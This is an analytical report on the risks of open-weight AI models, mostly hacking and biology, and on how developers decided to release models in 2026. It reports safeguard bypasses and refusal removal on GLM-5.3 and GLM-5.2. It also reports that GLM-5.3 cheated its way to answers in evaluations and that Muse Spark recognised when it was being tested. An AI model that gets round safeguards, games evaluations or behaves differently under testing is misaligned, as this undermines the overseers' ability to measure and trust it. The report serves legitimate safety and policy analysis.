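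Developers' own figures deserve some suspicion. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private software test, which Z.ai could not have prepared for. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, finds the same pattern more widely and estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

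CAISI and AISI also tested Kimi K3 together, and NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at building attacks but far behind the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts after the evaluators gave it a way into the network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be under 1% or over 40%. Even a low rate would matter to attackers who can try many networks.

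### GLM-5.3

Z.ai published a much stronger hacking model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, after delaying the release of the weights by two weeks for safety work. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put GLM-5.3 at 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. So open models have caught up much more in finding flaws than in turning them into working attacks. This probably explains why two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had already rated GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models in June, as Axios' *China's new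 open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported. They tested it on investigating incidents and finding flaws, while the government institutes' harder tests involved carrying out attacks.

Outside testers confirmed a large advance in GLM-5.3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular also saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Cheating makes scores harder to interpret, because a right answer may not reflect the skill being tested.

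Anthropic published the most alarming assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. GLM-5.3 did so in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic also used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

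Anthropic sells a competing product, but its finding about ability fits what the Japanese institute and CAISI measured. Its finding about safeguards is less important than it looks, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can remove its refusals. Better refusals would mainly have hindered people who use the model through a hosting company, and might have delayed a determined attacker by a few days.

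Researchers at Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 further behind than Anthropic's test suggests. They combine many hacking tests into one index, on which GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Lyptus Research measured how long a human would need for the hacking tasks a model can complete, and put open models 5.7 months behind (described in The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The gap in general ability is a little shorter, at four months on average since January 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

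| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, combined hacking tests | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models, length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, combined hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open models, general ability | 4 months |

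The figures differ partly because they cover different skills and models, so a rise from 4 months in one row to 6 in another is not evidence that the gap is widening. AISI's comparison with its own earlier tests is better evidence of the trend, and it shows the gap narrowing.

One experiment came closer to real conditions. When programmers fix a security flaw in Firefox, they publish the corrected source code some time before users receive the update. Anyone who studies the correction in the meantime can work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attack would have needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has over 200 million users, but *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026)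 notes that this was a controlled test and nobody was attacked.

### Attacks on real victims

The clearest documented harm from open weights is the creation of synthetic sexual images of children. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them. People have also fine-tuned open language models specifically for malicious work and published thousands of versions with the safeguards disabled. Many users of those versions presumably have harmless reasons for wanting them, so the number of versions does not measure how much crime they cause.

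Documented cyberattacks with open-weight models are rare. In August 2026 the security company Dream said that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The case is weak evidence about open weights, because Axios's report does not name the model behind the agents, and open-source agent software can run on a closed model.

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, made this the centre of his answer to Anthropic. According to Blanco, he thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster. If GLM-5.3 had let ordinary criminals shut down hospitals at will, people would have noticed the closures even if they could not identify the model.

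Five or six weeks without a known attack is much weaker evidence about smaller or quieter harms than about large, obvious ones. Investigators who find a break-in seldom know which program wrote the attack code, and nobody keeps central records of what people do with a downloaded model. Spies try to stay hidden for months, and criminals need time to build a new tool into their routine, so five or six weeks is a short test.

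### Biology

Later scrutiny weakened early claims that open models could help people make biological weapons. Princeton Engineering (2024) describes an MIT paper in which researchers used a model to obtain worrying information, but most of it was already on the internet, some of it on Wikipedia. Stanford HAI adds that OpenAI and the research institute RAND then made the missing comparison between people with a language model and people with only the internet. In both studies, the people with a language model did not do significantly better.

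Those models were far weaker than today's, and the results of newer trials are more mixed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet.

Laboratory work differs because a novice also has to handle the materials correctly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with language models or with only the internet. The tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic code. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference of about one person. So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected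 anything but a very large effect on the full process. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the data were also consistent with no benefit.

Neither trial compared open models with closed ones. The trials show what a person might gain from a mid-2025 language model, and the best open models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. An unmonitored open model would add risk to the extent that the developer of a closed model would have refused the same person or noticed what they were doing.

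Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues trained the model further on biology tasks and let it browse the web, and for hacking they trained it on security puzzles. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high risk in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it was not a substantial advance over them.

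This is the right kind of test for an open release, because it measures the model an attacker could make and not just the one the developer publishes. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the result applies only to gpt-oss. More than a year later, other developers have published much stronger models without reporting any comparable study. CAISI points out that Z.ai published no results on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2.

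CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, although it refused more often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows how readily the model answered but not whether an attacker would have learned anything useful.

### How long safeguards last

Refusals are the weakest protection for an open model because users can remove them and because the wording of a request often reveals little about the user's intent. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks as a technical exercise, with no mention of a crime. Security professionals make the same requests for good reasons. A closed developer can also consider who the customer is and what else they have been doing.

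Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because the model then has no hidden knowledge to recover. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and trained models from scratch on the rest. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, but were as good at unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning it when trained further on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

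Filtering training data has drawbacks and limits. Casper and colleagues note that the filter discarded many harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool. Their models had about 7 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size, and it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from less text, would need heavier filtering. Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's filtering of the data for gpt-oss made little difference.

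Casper and colleagues think the success of filtering depends on how it is done and what it removes. Its effects seem to last when it removes a whole field of science, but it seems to fail when it targets a narrow topic or a general habit such as toxic language. This makes filtering more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer could leave out most of virology and still have a model that is useful to office workers and programmers, but a model that has never seen a security flaw would be worse at writing secure code.

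Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic are working on modular training, which concentrates dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model. A developer could then leave that part out of the published version and keep it for vetted scientists. Filtering would require two separate models to do the same. If modular training works at full scale, it would remove one reason for keeping a generally useful model closed, though users could still try to teach the published version the missing knowledge.

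Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard on an open model, so developers can only hope to make this laborious and expensive. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* reported in October 2026 on a preprint that similarly found that no current approach withstands every kind of tampering. A safeguard that takes a team of specialists and a data centre to undo would still stop most amateurs, the group developers worry about most in biology, but it would hardly hinder a foreign intelligence service.

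### Attackers and defenders

Supporters of open models reply that defenders benefit from the same abilities, and in software there is good evidence for this. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had anything similar. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. It has also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Joshua Saxe, who led Meta's evaluation of AI hacking abilities, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* that he thinks AI has favoured defenders so far.

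Glasswing shows that defenders can gain a great deal from a closed model, so gains to defenders are not in themselves an argument for open weights. Open weights help the defenders whom a closed developer leaves out or turns away. The best-known case is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in, after closed models had blocked its questions. The AI researcher Andrew Ng cites it in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* as a clear example of how open models make defence easier. It is a single case, and the closed developers could have solved the problem by giving verified security teams fuller access, but Hugging Face needed help that day.

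Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believes that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that fast. Delangue and Papadatos are describing different defenders. A company that runs its software centrally can fix it for every customer in an afternoon. A hospital may depend on old machines that people are afraid to update, and a fix doesn't protect the hospital until someone installs it. The Firefox experiment shows how the fix itself can help attackers during that delay.

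In software, open models probably help defenders about as much as attackers over several years, because each fix permanently removes a flaw. The danger is mostly in the first months after a jump in model ability, for organisations that are slow to update.

Defenders have no such advantage in biology. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine, but testing and manufacturing it still take time, and an infection can spread around the world within weeks. The people who would use AI to design vaccines are also comparatively few and easy to identify, so a closed developer could give them access without releasing the model to everyone.

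### Misuse and copying of closed models

Criminals and spies misuse closed models too. In September 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against 30 organisations around the world. The tool carried out 80–90% of the operation without direct human control, although only a handful of the break-ins succeeded, according to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further abuses of Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic tries to estimate how much faster, wider or deeper AI let the attackers work. Anthropic thinks people pay too much attention to AI's role in building exploits, and that the greater danger is its help at every stage of an attack.

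Public evidence of AI-assisted attacks is therefore better for closed models than for open ones, but this does not show that closed models cause more harm. Anthropic could describe the 2025 attack in such detail because it held the records. If the same group had used an open model on its own machines, the victims might never have learned that AI was involved. Nobody has a count of attacks with open models that would allow a fair comparison, so nobody can calculate the marginal risk.

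In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that monitoring has discouraged attackers from using closed models, which could save them a lot of work but might expose their methods, targets and goals to defenders. He thinks this helped limit malicious use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 gave attackers a capable model that nobody was monitoring. His explanation is plausible for careful professionals, but it fits less well with the group that ran its campaign on Claude Code anyway, so the deterrent was at best partial.

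The other reply is that people will copy closed models anyway. Anyone who steals the weights gets the whole model, but distillation is the more visible problem because a competitor can do it through the ordinary service. Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. This is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, and cites the hacking ability of an earlier GLM model.

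If distillation has helped open developers as much as American companies allege, the lag between closed and open models depends partly on how well closed developers guard their services. A closed model then protects the public less than it appears to, because others are also using it to build the open model that will follow. But copying takes time, and thieves do not usually share what they steal widely, whereas open release makes a model available to criminals on the first day.

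### What a lag of a few months is worth

A developer that keeps a dangerous model closed can expect somebody else to publish a similar one within about six months. Some people think this makes the decision pointless. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that nobody could reserve these abilities for well-meaning people any longer.

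That was premature. In CAISI's tests two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview at building attacks. An open model came close in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. During those months, Glasswing's partners were finding flaws that criminals could not yet find as easily.

The value of such a delay depends on how fast defenders can use it. Suppose that a new ability would cost victims $2 billion a month if everyone got it at once, and that each month of warning lets defenders prevent a fifth of the remaining damage. After five months, the damage would start at about $660 million a month, a third of the original figure. After eight months, roughly the lag that AISI measured in 2025, it would start at about $340 million. In this example, the narrowing of the gap from eight months to five has roughly doubled the remaining damage. If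 defenders could prevent only a fiftieth each month, which may be more realistic for biology, a five-month delay would reduce the damage by only about 10%.

In biology, then, a delay gives defenders little time to prepare, but it still postpones the danger. Being the first to publish would also be more serious there, because the harm could be very large and defences would be slow to catch up.

The delay lasts only as long as every leading developer keeps its weights closed. If three companies had models of about the same ability and one published its weights, criminals could get that ability even if the other two stayed closed. Publishing the weights can also shorten the next delay, because competitors could build on them and reach the next level of ability sooner.

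The choice between open and closed release matters less when a company is well behind the frontier. Releasing the weights of a near-copy of GLM-5.3 would give attackers very little that is new, whereas releasing those of Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have given them a great deal.

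## Release policies and the reasons developers gave

gpt-oss was well behind OpenAI's strongest models when the company published it. Most American developers now follow the same pattern, publishing their weaker models and selling access to the stronger ones. They usually cite safety, but the arrangement also suits their business. To find out which reason mattered more, it helps to ask, for each decision, what criterion the company stated, who tested the model, what the company released, and whether its commercial position had changed.

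### OpenAI

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It published larger versions in May and August, while universities studied how convincing the text was and how people might abuse it. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had not set a threshold in advance, so nobody outside the company could tell what finding would have stopped the release. OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, so commercial motives explain this delay less well than most later ones, although critics then called it a publicity stunt.

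OpenAI acknowledged a commercial motive when it kept GPT-3 closed the following year. It said that selling access would help pay for research, that few people could run such a large model, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled the service.

OpenAI published no more open language models until gpt-oss in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI also faced new competition. That January, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with its open model R1, Altman had written that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

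OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July for more safety tests and approved it after its own attempts to make the model dangerous fell short of its threshold. The tests could have stopped the release, but this was unlikely because OpenAI had chosen to publish a model weaker than products it was already selling. Hundreds of versions with refusals removed soon appeared, as OpenAI's tests had given reason to expect. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

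A threshold had a more visible effect on Astra, a closed model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This rating led OpenAI to require stronger safeguards, but the company was selling access to Astra by the end of September. The new models that OpenAI announced between late September and early November were also closed.

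### Meta's turn to closed models

Meta has changed its policy more than any other large developer. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer because they are "more transparent and can be widely scrutinized", a passage quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*. He wanted to measure a model's harm against what people could quickly find with a search engine. He also expected governments and large institutions to keep criminals in check by using similar models with far more computing power.

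Zuckerberg said at the time that giving Llama away "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for closed developers, because Meta did not depend on selling access to AI models. The news report *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* cites that remark and describes how Meta's executives later came to feel that the company was falling behind. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory.

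The following month, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns (Fortune, 2025). Nobody outside Meta could tell whether he had learned something about the dangers or had come to value the models more.

In February 2025 Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework, which set written criteria for release based on three risk levels. Meta would release a model rated moderate, withhold one rated high until safeguards had brought the risk down to moderate, and stop developing one rated critical.

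The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the three levels but changes the measures for them. The measure for a high rating is now "Deploy with mitigations", which is mostly a change of wording, because both versions allow release once the safeguards work. Meta made a larger change for a critical rating, replacing the instruction to stop with "Develop with Mitigations", provided that catastrophic risks stay "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable.

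Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version of its rules "more rigorous". In some ways it is, since Meta now also tests for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer monitor, direct or shut down an AI system, and promises a report on the risks of every frontier model it releases, open or closed. But Meta announced the new rules together with its assessment of Muse Spark, the first model it judged by them, so outsiders could not read the rules before Meta knew the results.

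### What Meta's tests of Muse Spark found

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026 describes the clearest published case in which a risk threshold may have kept a model's weights private. Meta's testers could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute materially to a chemical or biological attack, so they rated it high risk. Meta then added safeguards, judged that these reduced the risk to moderate, and released the model as the basis of its own assistant, Meta AI.

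Those safeguards included refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent abusers, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Only the refusals could have come with a downloaded model. Even the reported refusal rates, such as 98% on one set of dangerous biology questions, are for the complete service, not the weights alone. An external team found several ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of these in its service before launch. The report therefore gives good reasons to treat an open release of the same model differently.

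Wang later explained to Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology, according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. He thought other laboratories were running into the same problem.

Meta's testers compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the hardest steps in making and using chemical and biological weapons. The best of the three scored slightly higher than Muse Spark on biological threats (56.3% against 50%), lower on chemical threats (53.3% against 66.7%), and the same on practical execution. A company that considered only the risk beyond what existing open models already pose might have decided that publishing Muse Spark would add little risk. If Wang's explanation is right, Meta instead applied a fixed threshold and accepted a stricter result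 than that comparison would have given.

Meta did most of this testing itself. Apollo Research, an independent group that studies deception by AI models, also tested Muse Spark and found that it recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model the group had examined. Meta then investigated and found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities or influenced the launch.

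### Meta's return to open weights

In September 2026 Mozilla observed that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks. Mozilla did not name the laboratory in that passage, but the dates fit Meta. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model, on 10 August and promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks.

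Meta took nine weeks to keep the promise. In the meantime it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it launched its most capable models, which customers can use only through Meta's paid programming interface and its coding product (Meta, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). Three days later it published Muse Spark Open. Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

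Meta has therefore ended 2026 with a mixed policy much like OpenAI's and Google's, although its open model is unusually large. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and anyone who accepts a licence with some commercial limits can download it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers. That is good for a small firm with confidential data, but it also means that someone with machines worth a few thousand dollars, or perhaps considerably more, could use a model of this size without a hosting company monitoring them.

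Meta released this model openly in October, after keeping its predecessor closed in April because of the danger. Meta says it gave the open version extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds its framework requires for release. Extra training does little to address the original concern, because users can remove refusals, and the monitoring that helped to justify the April launch does not work on a private machine. A test like OpenAI's, in which Meta tried to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could, would be better evidence. Meta published some results with the weights but said that the full evaluation report would come "soon", so downloads began before readers could use the report to check the decision.

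Marginal risk also does not easily explain both decisions. Open models had improved between April and October, so Muse Spark Open added less to what attackers already had. But when Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April, an open model already roughly matched it in biology.

Both decisions are consistent with Meta's commercial interests. In April, Muse Spark was Meta's best model. By October, Meta had a better model to sell, and giving away an older one might win developers from Chinese competitors at little cost. Meta had also begun to sell access to its models, so Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that open release would not reduce its revenue no longer applied to its best ones. M.G. Siegler writes in *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash* that Zuckerberg returned to his arguments for openness "at an opportune time", soon after the industry had rallied against restrictions.

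Kitson suggests European law as another motive, because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork. This probably explains little about Muse Spark Open, since the exemption covers only truly open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Muse Spark Open has a restricted licence and may well be powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The exemption is a more plausible motive for releasing Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and a standard open-source licence.

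### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has kept its Claude models closed, so its tests have mainly affected who can use a model and with what safeguards. In April 2026 it cited a leap in hacking ability when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5 came with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. (Mozilla notes that the index it uses scores Fable 5 with these fallbacks in place, so the score reflects what customers get.)

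Mythos Preview is the best example of a company giving up business because of what its model could do. Many customers would have paid for the model, but for about two months Anthropic offered the general public nothing of that class. The restriction may also have benefited Anthropic, for example through publicity and good relations with the large organisations that got early access. Still, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have chosen a shorter or looser restriction.

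Anthropic's stated criterion, whether a model has dangerous capabilities, does not explain why it keeps its weaker models closed. The company calls open models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. Several old Claude models are much less capable than models anyone can now download, so publishing one would add very little risk. Anthropic may want to protect its training methods or avoid the cost of preparing a release, or it may worry about what researchers would find. These could all be legitimate reasons.

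Google publishes its Gemma models, which are small enough to run on modest hardware, and keeps its larger Gemini models closed. When it released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said that it had tested whether the model could help people make harmful substances, because the model's scientific skills had improved, and that the risk was low. Google ran the tests and judged the results itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A small model is less likely to be dangerous and less likely to compete with Gemini, so this policy can satisfy both Google's safety staff and its sales staff. No public decision about Gemma shows what Google would do if the two groups disagreed.

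### Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek

Chinese developers more often publish their best models, which makes their safety decisions easier to see. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to work with security partners, then published them under a permissive licence. The delay may have been useful because partners could use the model to look for flaws in important software before criminals had it.

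However, Chinese developers ordinarily take 10 to 14 days to publish a model's weights after announcing it, according to RedMonk's count. Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3, according to the dates in Future AGI's *Open-Source AI News* (2026). Z.ai's delay for safety was therefore hardly longer than normal. Z.ai may have used the usual waiting period for safety work, or it may just have described that period as a safety measure. If it had found something alarming and waited two months, outsiders would have learned much more about its priorities.

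Z.ai helped write a risk management framework for open-weight models, but the Future of Life Institute found in June that the company had published no safety framework of its own. The public therefore had no threshold to compare GLM-5.3 against. The model's hacking ability was close to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. Z.ai made the opposite decision about GLM-5.3, so hacking ability alone cannot explain the two companies' choices.

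Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on the date it had promised. Four days earlier, the British and American government institutes had published their preliminary assessment, in which they found K3 weaker at hacking than the leading closed models. Moonshot may have been reassured by this finding, or it may have ignored the assessment.

DeepSeek released its open model R1 in January 2025 but did not publish a safety assessment until eight months later, with a paper in *Nature*. Its researchers found the model about as safe as an older OpenAI model, and safer with an added system that screens its answers, though people who download the weights can leave that system out. The assessment did not set a level of ability above which DeepSeek would keep a future model closed, and the Future of Life Institute found no safety framework from DeepSeek.

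These companies have strong commercial reasons to release their models' weights. Few foreign businesses would send confidential data to an unfamiliar company's servers in China, but many will run its model on their own servers. Competition also discourages long delays for testing. Future AGI counted nine notable language models whose weights became available in July 2026 alone. Mistral, a French company, kept its best model closed in 2024, but according to Kitson, it released the weights of the trillion-parameter Large 4 in 2026 to challenge the Chinese lead in open models.

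### The decisions side by side

| Model and date | Stated criterion or reason | Main testers | What the company did | Position in its own range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of misuse | OpenAI and universities | Published in stages over nine months | Best model, no product yet |
| OpenAI gpt-oss, 2025 | Below its "high" threshold after hostile training | OpenAI | Delayed, then published | Weaker than models on sale |
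| OpenAI Astra, 2026 | Reached "critical" for hacking | OpenAI | Sold access with stronger safeguards | Best model |
| Meta Muse Spark, April 2026 | "High" biological and chemical risk before safeguards | Meta, with Apollo Research on behaviour | Kept closed | Best model |
| Meta Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Security and performance | Meta | Kept closed | Best model |
| Meta Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Met its framework's thresholds | Meta | Published | Weaker than Muse Wonder |
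| Anthropic Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Leap in hacking ability | Anthropic | Restricted to selected organisations | Best model |
| Anthropic Fable 5, June 2026 | Safeguards for general use | Anthropic | Sold access | Among its best models |
| Google Gemma 3, 2025 | Low risk in tests | Google | Published | Weaker than Gemini |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Time for security work | Z.ai and partners | Published after about two weeks | Best model |
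| Moonshot Kimi K3, July 2026 | Promised date | British and American institutes, among others | Published on that date | Best model |

Dangerous abilities may have decided whether a model's weights became public in only one of these eleven cases, Muse Spark in April, and Meta openly released a later version within about six months. In three other cases (Astra, Mythos Preview and Fable 5), such abilities changed who could use a closed model or which safeguards it had. Safety concerns delayed GPT-2, gpt-oss and GLM-5.3, but their developers then published the weights of all three. In the other four cases, it isn't clear that any company would have decided differently without its safety tests.

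The small sample in the table leaves out models that companies never announced, including any they shelved because of alarming test results. The count therefore probably understates how often tests affect release decisions, by an amount nobody outside the companies can estimate.

### Why safety and commerce are hard to separate

A developer's most dangerous model is usually also its most valuable one, because customers pay for the same skills that help an attacker, such as writing complex software and carrying out long plans. A company that cared only about safety would keep its strongest model closed and publish a weaker one, and one that cared only about money would often do the same. Every American release in the table since 2025 fits both motives, so more cases of this kind would not settle which was stronger.

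Cases are useful when safety and commercial interest favor different release decisions. Some models are valuable but no more dangerous than what people can already download, and others are dangerous, but the company would gain by releasing them.

| | Publishing would add much danger | Publishing would add little danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Publishing would cost the company much** | Both motives favour keeping it closed: Muse Wonder, Astra | Only commerce favours keeping it closed |
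| **Publishing would benefit the company** | Only safety favours keeping it closed: perhaps GLM-5.3 | Both motives favour publishing: gpt-oss, Gemma 3 |

GLM-5.3 belongs in the bottom left if Anthropic's assessment of its hacking ability is right, and the commercial motive appears to have outweighed other concerns. Z.ai may dispute the placement, since it believes the model helps defenders find flaws. The top right contains closed models that are about as capable as the best open ones but still earn good money because customers like the service. Companies rarely explain why they keep these models closed, because nobody expects them to openly release a product that sells.

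Mythos Preview offers a different kind of evidence because Anthropic was choosing how many paying customers to admit, not whether to release the model openly. More customers would have meant more revenue but also more risk, and for two months Anthropic admitted few. This suggests that at least one company can put safety ahead of revenue for a short time. It is much weaker evidence of what the company would do if a restriction lasted two years and its competitors had no such restriction.

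Published thresholds could make motives easier to judge, but only if the company fixes them before it knows the results. Meta announced its revised framework together with Muse Spark's assessment. OpenAI wrote its threshold before it tested gpt-oss, which is better, but it could choose which model to put forward. At both companies, the people who set the limit, ran the tests and read the results worked for the firm that would profit from the decision, so a company could publish very similar documents whether or not its stated reasons were sincere.

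### Whether any developer distrusts itself

No developer is known to have said that nobody should trust it with a powerful model and published the weights for that reason. The argument from distrust would be simplest to apply in such a case. Altman's reasons for releasing gpt-oss were wide access and new research. Zuckerberg's reasons in 2024 were scrutiny and the balance between institutions, and the industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted stresses access, competition and American leadership. OpenAI's founders did distrust one another, but they had formed the company mainly because they distrusted Google.

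In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Zuckerberg argues that no person, company or government should hold superintelligence alone, because people are safest when many competing parties have it. For example, he says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win unjust cases, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He includes himself, writing that it would not be in the world's interest for him "or anyone else to be a sole decision-maker" on how companies deploy superintelligence.

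Zuckerberg's remedy relies on Meta's independent directors rather than open weights. They would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. Under the April framework, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk made the release decision. Zuckerberg supports open models elsewhere in the essay, but he promises only that Meta will publish "some" of them. Most people would get the superintelligence he wants to share widely as a service that Meta runs.

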